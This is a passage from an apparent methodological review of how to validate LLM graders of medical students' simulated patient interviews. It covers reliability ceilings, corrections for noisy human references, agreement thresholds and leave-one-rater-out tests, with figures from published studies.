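Even a grader without any errors cannot correlate perfectly with a noisy reference. Classical test theory treats each human score as a true score plus random error. "True score" here means the average that a large population of similar raters would give, so a mistake they all make is part of it. If V(t) is the variance of the true scores and V(x) the variance of the reference scores, the reliability R of the reference is V(t) / V(x). Random error is unrelated to the true score, so the covariance of the true and reference scores is just V(t). Their correlation is then:

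V(t) / √[V(t) × V(x)] = √R

Suppose a single rater has a reliability of 0.38. This is realistic for ratings of quality, since *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) estimates 0.37 for one trained rater judging second-language fluency. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average rating from several such raters, and the square root of that reliability is the ceiling on the LLM grader's correlation with the average.

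| Raters averaged | Reliability of the reference | Correlation of an error-free grader | Correlation of a grader as noisy as one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

The last column is the square root of the product of one rater's reliability and the reference's reliability. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives both ceilings for quadratic weighted kappa, assuming the grader's scores have the same mean and spread as the reference. Uto also simulated two raters scoring 1,000 essays. In the noisiest condition, the raters' kappa with each other was 0.48, while an error-free grader reached 0.80 against their average. A grader can therefore agree with the reference more closely than two people agree with each other, although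 many studies treat agreement between two people as the upper limit.

The same grader can score very differently against different human references. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 responses and a system whose scores correlated at 0.91 with the true ones. The system's correlation with the average of two raters was 0.86 when the raters correlated at 0.80 with each other, but 0.69 when they correlated at 0.40. When they tested different systems against different pairs of raters, some nearly perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones. This happened even when they ranked systems by the difference between human-human and system-human agreement.

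This makes published correlations hard to compare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which correlations between LLM and expert scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The lowest were mostly in open-ended counselling and complex clinical text. Those tasks may be harder for LLMs, but experts probably agree less on them too, which would lower the maximum correlation an LLM could reach.

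For some qualities, five raters are too few. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had 8 to 10 experts rate each transcript of simulated counselling. On four of the five scales, including empathy, a single expert's reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26. The paper gives reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings, with a warning that these do not apply directly to the averages it used. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 8 to 10 such experts would have a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.78. On the fifth scale, a single expert's reliability was 0.03. The simulated clients showed little resistance or ambivalence, so the experts had few chances to see the skill. Adding raters would help little here, and the study needs interviews in which clients show more resistance or ambivalence.

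### Correcting for a noisy reference

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling, √R, estimates how well the grader would correlate with the true scores. This is called correction for attenuation. If a grader correlates at 0.55 with a single rater whose reliability is 0.38, the corrected correlation is 0.55 / 0.62, or 0.89. The usual formula also divides by the square root of the grader's own reliability, but that step is wrong here because candidates will receive the grader's scores with their errors included.

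The result depends heavily on R, which small studies estimate badly. With an R of 0.50, the same 0.55 becomes 0.78, and with an R of 0.30 it becomes 1.00, so underestimating the humans' reliability makes the grader look better. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges against workers' ratings in 307 occupations, shows how wide the uncertainty can be. In the 237 occupations with enough raters for an estimate, the ratings had a reliability of 0.093, which implies a ceiling of about 0.30. But the published interval for the underlying correlation corresponds to ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40. The paper presents its ceiling as context that depends on assumptions, not as a limit on every judge.

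One of those assumptions is that the grader's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If both give extra credit to candidates who speak fluently, the grader can exceed the supposed ceiling, and the correction will then exaggerate its accuracy further. A correlation above the ceiling may also arise by chance. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), two people rated each of 12 dialogues for coherence, and their intraclass correlation was −0.04, yet an LLM's scores correlated at 0.76 with the human average. With so few dialogues and no measurable agreement between the humans, that correlation is very little evidence about the LLM, and no correction can change that.

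Gao and colleagues corrected instead for the narrow range of their students' scores. They estimated that the observed intraclass correlation of 0.51 would be about 0.72 in a more varied group. By the standard formula, that estimate requires scores spread about 1.75 times as widely as those in the study. It also assumes that the grader would follow faculty scores equally well among weaker students, few of whom took part. Because each interview had only one rater, the study could not estimate the faculty's reliability or correct for it.

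A corrected correlation also isn't comparable with a human rater's uncorrected one, so for a fair comparison either both should be corrected or neither. In the study of spoken fluency, the automatic scorer's corrected correlation was 0.83, while a single trained rater's correlation with the consensus of 80 raters was 0.62. The paper warns against treating 0.83 as the human standard.

Loukina and colleagues recommend another measure, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). Suppose the average squared difference between the grader and one human rater is 5, and double scoring shows that the rater's error variance is 3. The grader's average squared distance from the true score is then 5 − 3 = 2. If the human scores have a variance of 8, the true scores have a variance of 8 − 3 = 5, and PRMSE is 1 − 2/5, or 0.60. Unlike a correlation, PRMSE calculated this way falls when the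 grader is too strict or too lenient. Calculating PRMSE still requires a good estimate of the rater's error variance, and Casabianca and colleagues (2023) note in *PRMSE for Automated Scores* that there is no widely accepted minimum value for using a grader.

At least two people should score a good share of the interviews independently, so that researchers can estimate R from the study's own data. The paper should report the uncorrected result first, then show how the corrected result changes across plausible values of R.

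### Blinding raters and settling disagreements

Raters should not see the LLM's score or explanation, since a plausible explanation may persuade them. They also should not see each other's scores until they have recorded their own. Blinding adds little work beyond some administration, though it prevents experts from using the LLM to find passages quickly.

Averaging the raters' scores is usually enough for rating scales, and an odd number of raters can settle checklist items by majority vote. Discussion can uncover a passage that someone missed, but it takes time and can let a confident rater sway the others. The study should keep the independent scores recorded before any discussion, because later scores can't be used to measure the raters' reliability.

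Settling disputes also inflates the measured accuracy of the people whose scores went into the reference, which puts an LLM that had no part in making it at a disadvantage. Schiött, Ivegren and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs on grading clinical reasoning in simulated rheumatology interviews. The human experts initially agreed on 65% of grades, and the paper reports their correctness as 82.3%. If two experts agree on 65% of grades and every dispute ends with one of them being right, their average score against the final reference must be 65% plus half of 35%, or 82.5%. The experts' 82.3% may therefore mostly reflect how the study settled disagreements.

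To save money, a study may ask experts to settle only the items on which the LLM and the original examiner disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this "discrepant resolution" in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) and advises against using it alone to estimate accuracy. The LLM and the examiner can agree and both be wrong, so experts must also check at least a sample of the items on which they agree. Where no trustworthy reference exists, the FDA recommends reporting agreement and avoiding terms such as "sensitivity", which imply a known right answer.

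### A study of disputed items

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater*, checked both kinds of item. They used transcripts of 240 student-SP encounters from a final history-taking examination, with six cases and 8,405 checklist items. An examiner had scored each encounter on the spot, and a DeepSeek model scored the transcript independently. The two agreed on 7,523 items (89.5%).

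Three experts, blinded to both scores, rescored the 882 disputed items and reached a majority on 818 of them. The LLM matched that majority on 65.5% and the examiner on 27.9%. On the remaining items neither did, which is possible when an item has more than two possible scores. The experts also checked 752 of the agreed items and confirmed 99.1%. Applying that rate to all the agreed items gives each scorer's overall accuracy:

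| | Items | LLM correct | Examiner correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed (estimated from the sample) | 7,523 | 7,455 | 7,455 |
| Disputed, with an expert majority | 818 | 536 | 228 |
| Total | 8,341 | 7,991 (96%) | 7,683 (92%) |

The other 64 disputed items could change either total by less than one percentage point. The LLM's lead is therefore about 4 points over the whole examination, compared with 38 points on the disputed items.

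The success rate on disputed items is misleading because it leaves out every item both scorers got right. It shows which scorer is better, but not how good either one is. Two graders who score yes/no items with 99% and 98% accuracy and make independent errors would disagree on only 3% of items, and the better one would be right on 67% of those. Two much worse graders, with accuracies of 80% and 66%, would produce the same 67%.

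The examiner mostly erred by giving too much credit. Of the disputed items that the experts scored zero, the examiner had also scored 26.1% zero, compared with 69.3% for the LLM. This fits the leniency that earlier researchers found in SPs' checklists, but a faulty transcript would produce the same pattern. If the speech-recognition software drops a question that the examiner heard, the examiner will give credit for it, but the LLM and an expert reading the same transcript will not.

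Feng and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that a reference independent of the transcript is needed to establish whether the LLM could replace a second human rater. A fairly small number of expert errors caused by the transcript would change the result. The LLM matched the experts on 308 more disputed items than the examiner did, so the two scorers would tie if the transcript had misled the experts on 154 items that the examiner had scored correctly. That is 19% of the disputed items but under 2% of the whole examination. Giving the experts the audio for each disputed passage would show whether the transcript had misled them, with modest extra effort.

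The experts also often disagreed with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.45. They were judging items on which two scorers had already disagreed, so they would probably have agreed more on the rest. For a yes/no item with both answers equally common, a kappa of 0.45 means that two experts agree about 72% of the time. If their errors were independent, each expert would be right about 84% of the time and the majority of three about 93%. Experts who read the same transcript under the same rubric will share some errors, so the majority is probably right less often than that. The LLM still had an advantage when Feng and colleagues used only unanimous verdicts, and when they used one expert at a time.

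The procedure is an attractive way to score examinations because experts would review about four items per encounter instead of 35, and the audit suggests that fewer than 1% of the scores they skip are wrong. But high accuracy on items does not make the LLM safe to use alone. Correcting the disputed items changed the LLM's grade band for 19.2% of encounters and the examiner's for 29.2%. The choice of model also matters, since two others matched the experts on only about half of the disputed items.

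The corrected scores are suitable for students but not as a reference for testing the LLM's accuracy. The LLM's scores helped determine which items the experts saw, and all other items kept the score on which the LLM and the examiner agreed. The FDA warns that comparing a test with a procedure that uses the test's own results tends to overstate agreement.

### Counting candidates and cases

A study with 8,405 item scores contains less information than 8,405 independent scores would, because items from the same interview share a candidate, a recording and an examiner. One mumbled interview may cause a dozen errors at once. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per interview and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same interview. With 35 items and a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 2.7, so 8,405 items provide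 about as much information as 3,100 independent ones. Adding items to the checklist helps less and less, and at this ρ, 240 interviews can never provide more information than 4,800 independent items.

Feng and colleagues allowed for this with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples students at random, keeping each student's items together, and recalculates the result. The 95% interval for the LLM's lead on disputed items was 30.7 to 44.3 points. Treating those items as independent would have given roughly 31.6 to 43.8. The difference is small because each encounter supplied only three or four disputed items.

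However, resampling students does not show how the grader would perform on a new case. If the rubric for one case has an ambiguous item, it affects every student who gets that case, and testing more students will only measure the same fault more precisely. Feng's study used six cases, so its sample for predicting performance on a new case is six. Gao and colleagues had three cases, and the intraclass correlation between LLM and faculty ranged from 0.36 to 0.63 across them. With 25 to 35 students per case, much of that range could be chance. The 174 consensus ratings in *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* come from only ten cases.

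The human raters are also a sample, and Burke's 14,280 scores compare ChatGPT with only four SPs on one case. Each SP scored 3,570 elements, so one SP with a 29% error rate could have made all 1,023 errors. The study therefore gives strong evidence about those notes but much weaker evidence about SPs in general.

For total scores, each interview supplies one pair of numbers, however many items are scored. If the true correlation between grader and reference is 0.70, a study of 30 candidates will typically give a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.85, and a study of 100 will give about 0.58 to 0.79. These intervals hold only if the candidates are independent, and they don't cover new cases.

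The candidates should also resemble those the grader will eventually score. The FDA warns that a diagnostic test looks too accurate if a study includes only very healthy and very sick people. Similarly, a grader can look excellent on a set of very strong and very weak interviews, although most of the consequential decisions concern candidates near the pass mark. A school that can afford a reference for 240 interviews would usually learn more from 20 candidates on each of 12 cases than from 80 on each of three. The school has to write and check more rubrics, but it can then leave out one case at a time while developing the prompt and test the grader on a case it was not tuned for.

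## Comparing the LLM grader with individual human raters

A reference standard lets researchers measure how closely an LLM grader follows human scores, but someone still has to decide how much agreement is enough. Testing organisations have often used fixed thresholds. Newer studies check whether the grader agrees with the human raters as well as an individual rater agrees with the others. A poor grader can pass this test if the human raters agree poorly with each other, even though the test seems a natural condition for replacing a human rater.

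### Fixed thresholds

The best-known thresholds come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), who wrote guidelines for automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests. Casabianca and colleagues describe how testing programmes apply them:

- The quadratic weighted kappa or the correlation between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- The kappa between automated and human scores should be at most 0.10 lower than the kappa between two human raters.
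- The average automated and human scores should differ by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

The 0.70 threshold is a convention. At a correlation of 0.70, the grader accounts for about half the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49), and an examination's pass mark gives no reason to think half is the right amount.

A grader can pass one of the first two rules and fail the other, depending on how well the human raters agree. Suppose two human raters' scores correlate at R, and the grader's scores correlate at c with the true scores, which are the averages that many such raters would give. The grader's correlation with one rater is then c√R. This correlation is at least 0.70 if c is at least 0.70/√R, and it is no more than 0.10 below R if c is at least (R − 0.10)/√R. The table uses correlations for both rules.

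| Correlation between two humans | One human's correlation with the true scores | Grader needs, to reach 0.70 | Grader needs, to drop by at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | impossible | 0.37 |

When the raters correlate at 0.90, only a good grader can pass either rule. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* reports weighted kappas of 0.90 to 0.92 between people who graded short written answers, so some kinds of marking reach this level. At a correlation of 0.50, only a nearly perfect grader passes the first rule, while one that is clearly worse than a human rater can pass the second. At 0.30, no grader can pass the first rule, but one that captures only 13% of the variance in the true scores can pass the second.

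If human raters disagree too much to meet the 0.70 rule themselves, retraining them or averaging ratings from more of them is better than dropping the rule, which would leave only the lenient one. A good LLM grader can then meet the 0.70 rule, which still excludes bad graders.

The rule about averages detects differences in severity, which a correlation cannot show. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT Versus Human Proctors*, Thomas, Szalacha and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4 regrade 127 written notes that one physician had already graded. ChatGPT's average score was one point higher than the physician's, out of 28, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations of the physician's scores. The share of students with honours rose from 64% under the physician's grading to 93% under ChatGPT's.

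The higher average explains only part of that rise. ChatGPT's scores also had less than half the spread of the physician's, so nearly everyone scored a little above the cutoff. If the scores were roughly normal, adding one point to each of the physician's scores would have given honours to about 73%. Studies should therefore compare the spread of the scores as well as their averages.

The grader that Gao and colleagues tested in Beijing would fail two of the three rules. Its total scores had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the faculty's, and the averages differed by 1.26 points, or 0.37 standard deviations of the faculty scores. Nobody can apply the third rule, because only one person scored each interview. The difference in averages was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the averages match, because the 95% interval for the difference reached 3 points.

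Gao and colleagues' figures show that the LLM scored weaker students lower than the faculty did, although the paper also says that it gave these students relatively high scores. The LLM's lowest total was 77 and the faculty's was 84, and the faculty's scores exceeded the LLM's by more at the lower end of the range. The LLM is therefore more likely to fail a student whom the faculty would pass than to pass one whom they would fail, but a school that relied on the written conclusion would worry about the second mistake.

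### Leaving out one rater at a time

A leave-one-rater-out comparison shows how well a person would have done on the same interviews, which fixed thresholds do not. The researcher removes one human rater, averages the scores of the others, and measures how well the removed rater agrees with that average. After doing this for every rater, the researcher measures how well the LLM agrees with the human average and ranks it among the human raters.

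Hasan and colleagues used this method on the grader in SOPHIE 2.0, an online platform where clinicians and students practise difficult conversations with an AI patient. The grader reads a transcript and scores three skills, called Empower, Be Explicit and Empathize. For the test, it scored recorded interviews that the 13 SPs taking part, pooled as one rater, and four video raters had also scored. These are the results for the overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

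| Rater | Compared with | Correlation | Average error | ICC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM (GPT-5.4) | All five human sources | 0.759 | 0.106 | 0.746 (0.64–0.83) |
| SPs in the interviews | Four video raters | 0.680 | 0.155 | 0.633 (0.49–0.74) |
| Video rater 0 | Other four sources | 0.806 | 0.111 | 0.780 (0.68–0.85) |
| Video rater 1 | Other four sources | 0.625 | 0.145 | 0.596 (0.43–0.72) |
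| Video rater 2 | Other four sources | 0.825 | 0.128 | 0.744 (0.62–0.83) |
| Video rater 3 | Other four sources | 0.642 | 0.126 | 0.638 (0.50–0.74) |

The LLM ranked second on the ICC and third on correlation, and it had the lowest average error. Hasan and colleagues conclude that it performed in the upper range of the human raters, even though it only had transcripts. The intervals overlap a lot, so the exact ranking means little, but the LLM clearly wasn't an outlier.

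The comparison slightly favored the LLM, because its reference averaged five raters while each human's averaged four, and an average of five contains less noise. The five human correlations imply that a single rater has a reliability of about 0.60. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of four such raters has a reliability of 0.86 and the average of five has 0.88, which would raise the LLM's correlation by only about 0.01.

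The choice of raters in the reference matters more. When Hasan and colleagues left out the scores of the SPs in the interviews, the LLM's ICC fell to 0.702 and its correlation to 0.719. Both the LLM and the SPs are then compared with the same four video raters, and the LLM's lead in ICC shrinks from 0.113 to 0.069. Even this lead may be too large, because differences in severity among the pooled SPs lower their ICC.

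Hasan and colleagues also chose the LLM from ten combinations of model and reasoning setting, based on their results on these same interviews. The best of ten usually does well partly by luck. The ten correlations ranged from 0.641 to 0.774, with a median of 0.749, so the chosen grader's 0.759 was fairly ordinary and is probably not inflated by much. Its lead over the human raters on average error is less certain, because it had the smallest error of the ten. The median error was 0.128, which would have ranked in the middle of the human raters. The data support the claim that the LLM did about as well as a typical rater on this task, but not that it made smaller errors than all of them. Scoring a new set of interviews with the chosen grader would settle this.

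The table gives little information about rater severity, even though it reports the absolute-agreement ICC, because Hasan and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores before calculating it.

The comparison with individual humans also covers only the overall score, so it doesn't show the grader's weakness on Be Explicit. The chosen GPT-5.4 grader correlated with the human average at 0.426 on this skill, compared with 0.799 on Empower and 0.670 on Empathize. The older GPT-4.1 reached 0.598 on Be Explicit, and both it and its smaller version did better on this skill than all eight configurations of newer models. Hasan and colleagues do not know why. A school therefore can't assume that a newer model will agree more closely with its raters, and has to check each sub-score when it changes models.

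The weak component, Be Explicit, also limited what the researchers could learn from the platform. They had the grader score 59 new participants, each in two conversations. The average score rose from the first conversation to the second on Empower and Empathize but hardly changed on Be Explicit. The participants may not have improved at being explicit, or the grader may have failed to detect an improvement.

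"Within the range of human raters" is also an easier standard than it sounds, because the weakest rater sets the lower limit. In SOPHIE's data that limit was an ICC of 0.596. If a fifth video rater had reached only 0.40, a grader at 0.45 would also have fallen within the human range. Comparing the grader with the average human rater, or with raters who have passed a certification test, avoids letting the weakest rater set the standard.

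### The alternative annotator test

A ranking does not account for chance. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) turns the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test. It holds out one human rater and checks, for each item, whether the LLM or the held-out rater comes closer to the remaining raters. It then tests whether the LLM does at least as well as the held-out rater, minus a margin fixed in advance to allow for the LLM being cheaper. The test repeats this for every rater, and the LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

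The comparison is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the LLM is good enough. A small study will usually fail to provide that evidence, whereas in an ordinary significance test it will often find "no significant difference" between the LLM and the humans, which readers may take as approval of the LLM.

The test requires the same people to rate every item. A panel of experts watching recordings can do this, but the SPs and examiners in a live examination each see only some of the candidates. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the requirement. For a panel of three, their version works as follows:

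1. Draw a random sample of the items with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. Draw three human ratings for each item, whoever gave them, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three ratings with the LLM's and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat the procedure many times. The LLM passes if, in more than 95% of the repetitions, the replacement lowers alpha by less than the margin.

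By default, the margin is 10% of the humans' disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha. If the human alpha is 0.80, the margin allows it to fall to 0.78 when an LLM replaces a rater. Omar and colleagues tried 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The LLMs passed in 35% of the 201 combinations tested, and in 47% when each used its best prompting technique. About 100 items were often enough.

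Few studies of clinical interviews could run either test, because both need at least three human ratings of each item. SOPHIE's test interviews had five, so they would be a good place to start.

The margin also grows as the humans disagree more. In a panel of three, two of the three pairs of raters include the LLM. If the panel's alpha is roughly the average of the three pairs, then with a human alpha of 0.80, the LLM's agreement with the humans has to reach about 0.77. With a human alpha of 0.20, the margin is 0.08, and the LLM's agreement with the humans also has to reach only 0.08. Given enough items, a grader that does little better than chance could pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.20, but that minimum is far too low for scores that affect candidates.

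### When the humans disagree

*Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* compares LLM graders with human raters who agreed even less with each other. Twenty Japanese residents each interviewed a human SP and a chatbot. Two educators independently scored the 40 transcripts from 1 to 6 on six domains, then settled their differences by discussion. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro each scored every transcript once, using the rubric but no scored examples.

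| Comparison | ICC, overall score | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| One educator and the other, before discussion | 0.14 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and the educators' consensus | 0.22 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking and the educators' consensus | 0.04 | 1.50 |

Gemini's scores agreed with the consensus better than the educators' scores had agreed with each other. GPT-5.2's ICC was 0.10 lower than the educators', which is the largest drop the second threshold allows. If a grader only had to be as good as a human, Gemini would pass and GPT-5.2 would be borderline. But matching the educators isn't enough to recommend a grader, because their overall scores never matched exactly and were more than one point apart on over half of the transcripts.

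Both models would fail the rule about averages. Their average scores were about 2.7 and 3.7 standard deviations below the consensus, using the standard deviation of the residents' average scores. The educators would fail it too, because one was more than a point stricter than the other. If the consensus was midway between them, the stricter educator's average was about 4.6, half a point above Gemini's.

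Gemini's ranking was closer to the consensus (rank correlation 0.62) than GPT-5.2's (0.31), so part of Gemini's low ICC comes from marking everyone about a point lower. But the study can't show whether either model is a good grader, because it has no trustworthy scores to compare them with. When two raters agree this poorly, it makes sense to rewrite the rubric and retrain the raters before testing any LLM.

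*The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (Yokose, 2025), an earlier study from the same department, compared ChatGPT-4 with pairs of physicians on 11 students' interviews and notes. It also found poor agreement, with an ICC of zero for the total score. The physicians had watched videos while ChatGPT read transcripts, which may explain some of the disagreement. ChatGPT-4 gave higher scores than the physicians, with a median total of 30 compared with 24, whereas the newer models in the later study gave much lower scores than the educators. The two studies had different candidates and mostly different raters, so the change of model may not be the only reason for the reversal.

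Changes in human scoring can affect the agreement between an LLM and human graders more than the choice of model does. In *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment*, Shakur, Holcomb and colleagues (2024) had LLMs read transcripts of 2,027 interviews from the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center and score one item, whether the student summarised the patient's history. GPT-4's kappa with the human graders was 0.42 for the 2019 examination, 0.56 for 2020, 0.87 for 2021 and 0.88 for 2022. The model was the same throughout, and Shakur and colleagues conclude that the human grading had most likely changed.

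The share of students who received full credit can't explain the jump in kappa between 2020 and 2021, because it was 70% in both years. In 2019 it was 89%, which would lower kappa by itself. The LLMs also agreed with each other about equally often in all four years, which makes a change in the recordings a less likely explanation. A school would have rejected GPT-4 if it had validated it on the 2019 scores, but accepted it on the 2022 scores. The paper's headline kappa of 0.88 comes from the later years.

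At the same university, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to grade the notes that students write after an encounter. Thomas and colleagues cite the study's results as up to 89.7% agreement with human graders, a kappa of 0.79 and an estimated 91% less human effort. These two early studies showed that LLMs could do useful grading, but neither tested how well an LLM scores a whole interview, because one covered a single item and the other graded only written notes.

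### Checklist items and communication ratings

Most studies that scored both what the candidate asked and how they communicated found closer agreement on what they asked. The statistics and candidates differ between rows of the table, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Statistic | History taking | Communication or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 chest-pain interviews, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro | Kappa | 0.89 | 0.62–0.64 |
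| 92 Beijing students, DeepSeek-V3 | ICC | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 50 pairs of scores, fine-tuned medical LLM | ICC | 0.79 | 0.63–0.65 |
| 40 Japanese transcripts, Gemini 3.0 Pro | ICC | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 11 Japanese students, ChatGPT-4 | ICC | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The chest-pain figures come from *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*. The kappa of 0.89 covers 660 decisions about whether a student had obtained a piece of history. The test conditions were nearly ideal, because a physician typed the transcripts by hand, another checked them, and the researchers removed SP errors along with the affected items. Automatic transcripts and SP errors would probably lower the agreement.

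The lower kappas, 0.62 for ChatGPT and 0.64 for Gemini, are for diagnostic reasoning, planning and counselling. Only one physician scored the interviews, so we don't know how closely a second physician would have agreed with the first on these items. If the kappa between two physicians would also be only 0.62, the rubric is as likely to be at fault as the models.

The gap in Gao's study has a similar problem. Faculty gave half the students between 47 and 49 of the 50 communication points, and they also differed in severity, so even an excellent grader would have had trouble agreeing with their scores. The Japanese educators agreed equally badly on history taking and communication, with an ICC of 0.13 for both, which may be why Gemini's figures for the two are so close.

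The third row comes from *A Medical Large Language Model-Based System Improves History-Taking Performance Among Medical Students*, in which a fine-tuned LLM scored several qualities separately. Agreement was higher for logical organisation (0.87) and clinical reasoning (0.85), even though both require judgment, than for completeness of the history (0.79), humanistic care (0.65) and communication skills (0.63). Agreement may depend on whether the evidence is in the words, since a transcript preserves the order of a candidate's questions but not a kind tone of voice. However, this doesn't explain why the chest-pain study found lower agreement on reasoning.

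SOPHIE's results show that an LLM can match human ratings of communication fairly well when those ratings are good. Agreement was higher partly because the human ratings were averaged across five sources. By the reliability estimate above, the same grader's correlation with only one of those raters would have been a little over 0.6, still about twice the 0.28 that Gao and colleagues found for communication. SOPHIE's human raters had training in the rating criteria, while Gao's faculty had only a brief orientation.

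Agreement can depend as much on the type of station as on the type of item. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, GPT-4o-mini and human evaluators scored 67 dialogues from 14 stations. Their ICC was 0.41 overall but 0.85 on stations where the student only talked to a patient and had no documents to analyse. An average over a whole examination can therefore hide that a grader works well on some types of station and not on others.

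*Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* covered communication in the most detail, with up to 28 items per interview, each scored from 1 to 5. The four models, all from 2024, matched the experts' consensus exactly on 27 to 44% of the scores and came within one point on 67 to 87%. Choosing the best prompt for each item raised the top figures to 52% and 91%. The researchers chose those prompts using the same scores they used to measure agreement, and they call the result a theoretical upper bound. Each item had only about six scores, so much of the improvement could be due to chance.

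Even a useless grader can have high agreement within one point. One that gave every item a 4 would be within one point whenever the experts gave a 3, 4 or 5, so if they did so on 85% of the items, it would reach 85%. It would do equally well on the study's third measure, which counts only whether the two scores are both 2 or below or both 3 or above. A study that reports such figures should also report the result for the best constant score and an individual expert's agreement with the consensus, since readers can't tell from the consensus alone how often one expert would have matched it.

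### Evidence for feedback, second ratings and sole scoring

When the grader is used for feedback, the most useful evidence is its error rate on individual items, measured separately for things the student did and things the student did not do. Suppose a student covers 32 of 40 checklist items and the grader marks 95% of each kind correctly. On average, it will report 7.6 real omissions and 1.6 false ones, so about one in six of its criticisms will be wrong. That is acceptable if students can check each criticism against the transcript. Differences in severity matter less, as long as nobody uses the score to predict the examination result.

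A test with one or two dozen interviews per case, including many weak ones, can be enough to start using a grader for feedback. The chest-pain study comes close to this for history items on its one case. Satisfaction surveys can't replace such a test. In SOPHIE's study, 83% of participants found the feedback helpful, but they had no way of knowing how often it was correct. The chest-pain study had reviewers judge the written feedback, but the reviewers included ChatGPT and Gemini, which were judging their own work.

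High overall agreement can be misleading when the LLM grader provides second ratings. Suppose an examiner scores 8 items in 100 wrongly and the grader scores 4 wrongly. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 12 items, and an expert who reviews those items will find all 8 of the examiner's errors. If the grader shares 2 of the examiner's errors, agreement rises from 88% to 92%, but the grader is less useful because the expert reviews only 8 items and finds only 6 of the examiner's errors.

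The evidence for this use should therefore come from experts who check both disputed and agreed items, as in the study by Feng and colleagues. It should also include the number of reviews per interview, because the school has to pay for them. Williamson and colleagues wrote their thresholds for automated scores used together with human ones, so those thresholds are a reasonable minimum here.

*Pre-Annotation of Student Questions in OSCE Transcripts* describes having an LLM mark the essential elements of a transcript before anyone has scored the interview, and a human expert then corrects the marks. This saves time, but the expert's judgment is no longer independent of the LLM's, so the result can't count as a second rating. To find out how many of the LLM's mistakes experts accept, researchers would need to compare experts who see its marks with experts who don't.

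Using the LLM grader as the only scorer requires much stronger evidence, because no person will catch its errors. The grader should meet the thresholds on new candidates and new cases when compared with several trained raters who agree well with each other. Williamson and colleagues also call for evidence on how the scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalize across tasks and test forms, and how they affect subgroups of candidates. For interviews, the subgroups should include candidates with different accents and first languages.

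The school also has to test the grader's pass or fail decisions. To be 95% confident that the grader passes fewer than 5% of the candidates who should fail, the school needs to test it on at least 59 such candidates, and the grader must fail every one of them. Most of the studies above had fewer than 59 candidates in total. The Beijing study had 92, but the lowest faculty score was 84 out of 100, so it probably included nobody who should have failed. None of these studies provides enough evidence to justify letting the grader score candidates alone.

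An LLM grader can match a human rater at every station and still make the whole examination less reliable. In the invented ten-case examination used earlier to explain generalizability, the person variance was 1, the person-by-case variance 4 and the rater error variance 2. With a different human rater at each station, the generalizability coefficient was 0.63. Suppose one LLM with the same error variance replaces all the raters, but a quarter of that variance comes from errors that repeat for the same candidate at every station, perhaps because the LLM scores terse speakers too low. Averaging across stations does not reduce this part, so the coefficient falls to 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.15), or 0.49.

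At any one station, the LLM would agree with a human rater as well as before. A generalizability study of the LLM's scores alone would even show an improvement, to 0.73, because the consistent error would be counted as a real difference between candidates. To detect the problem, the school has to have both people and the LLM score the same candidates across the whole examination, then compare the final results.

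## Why repeated runs of one model do not count as several raters

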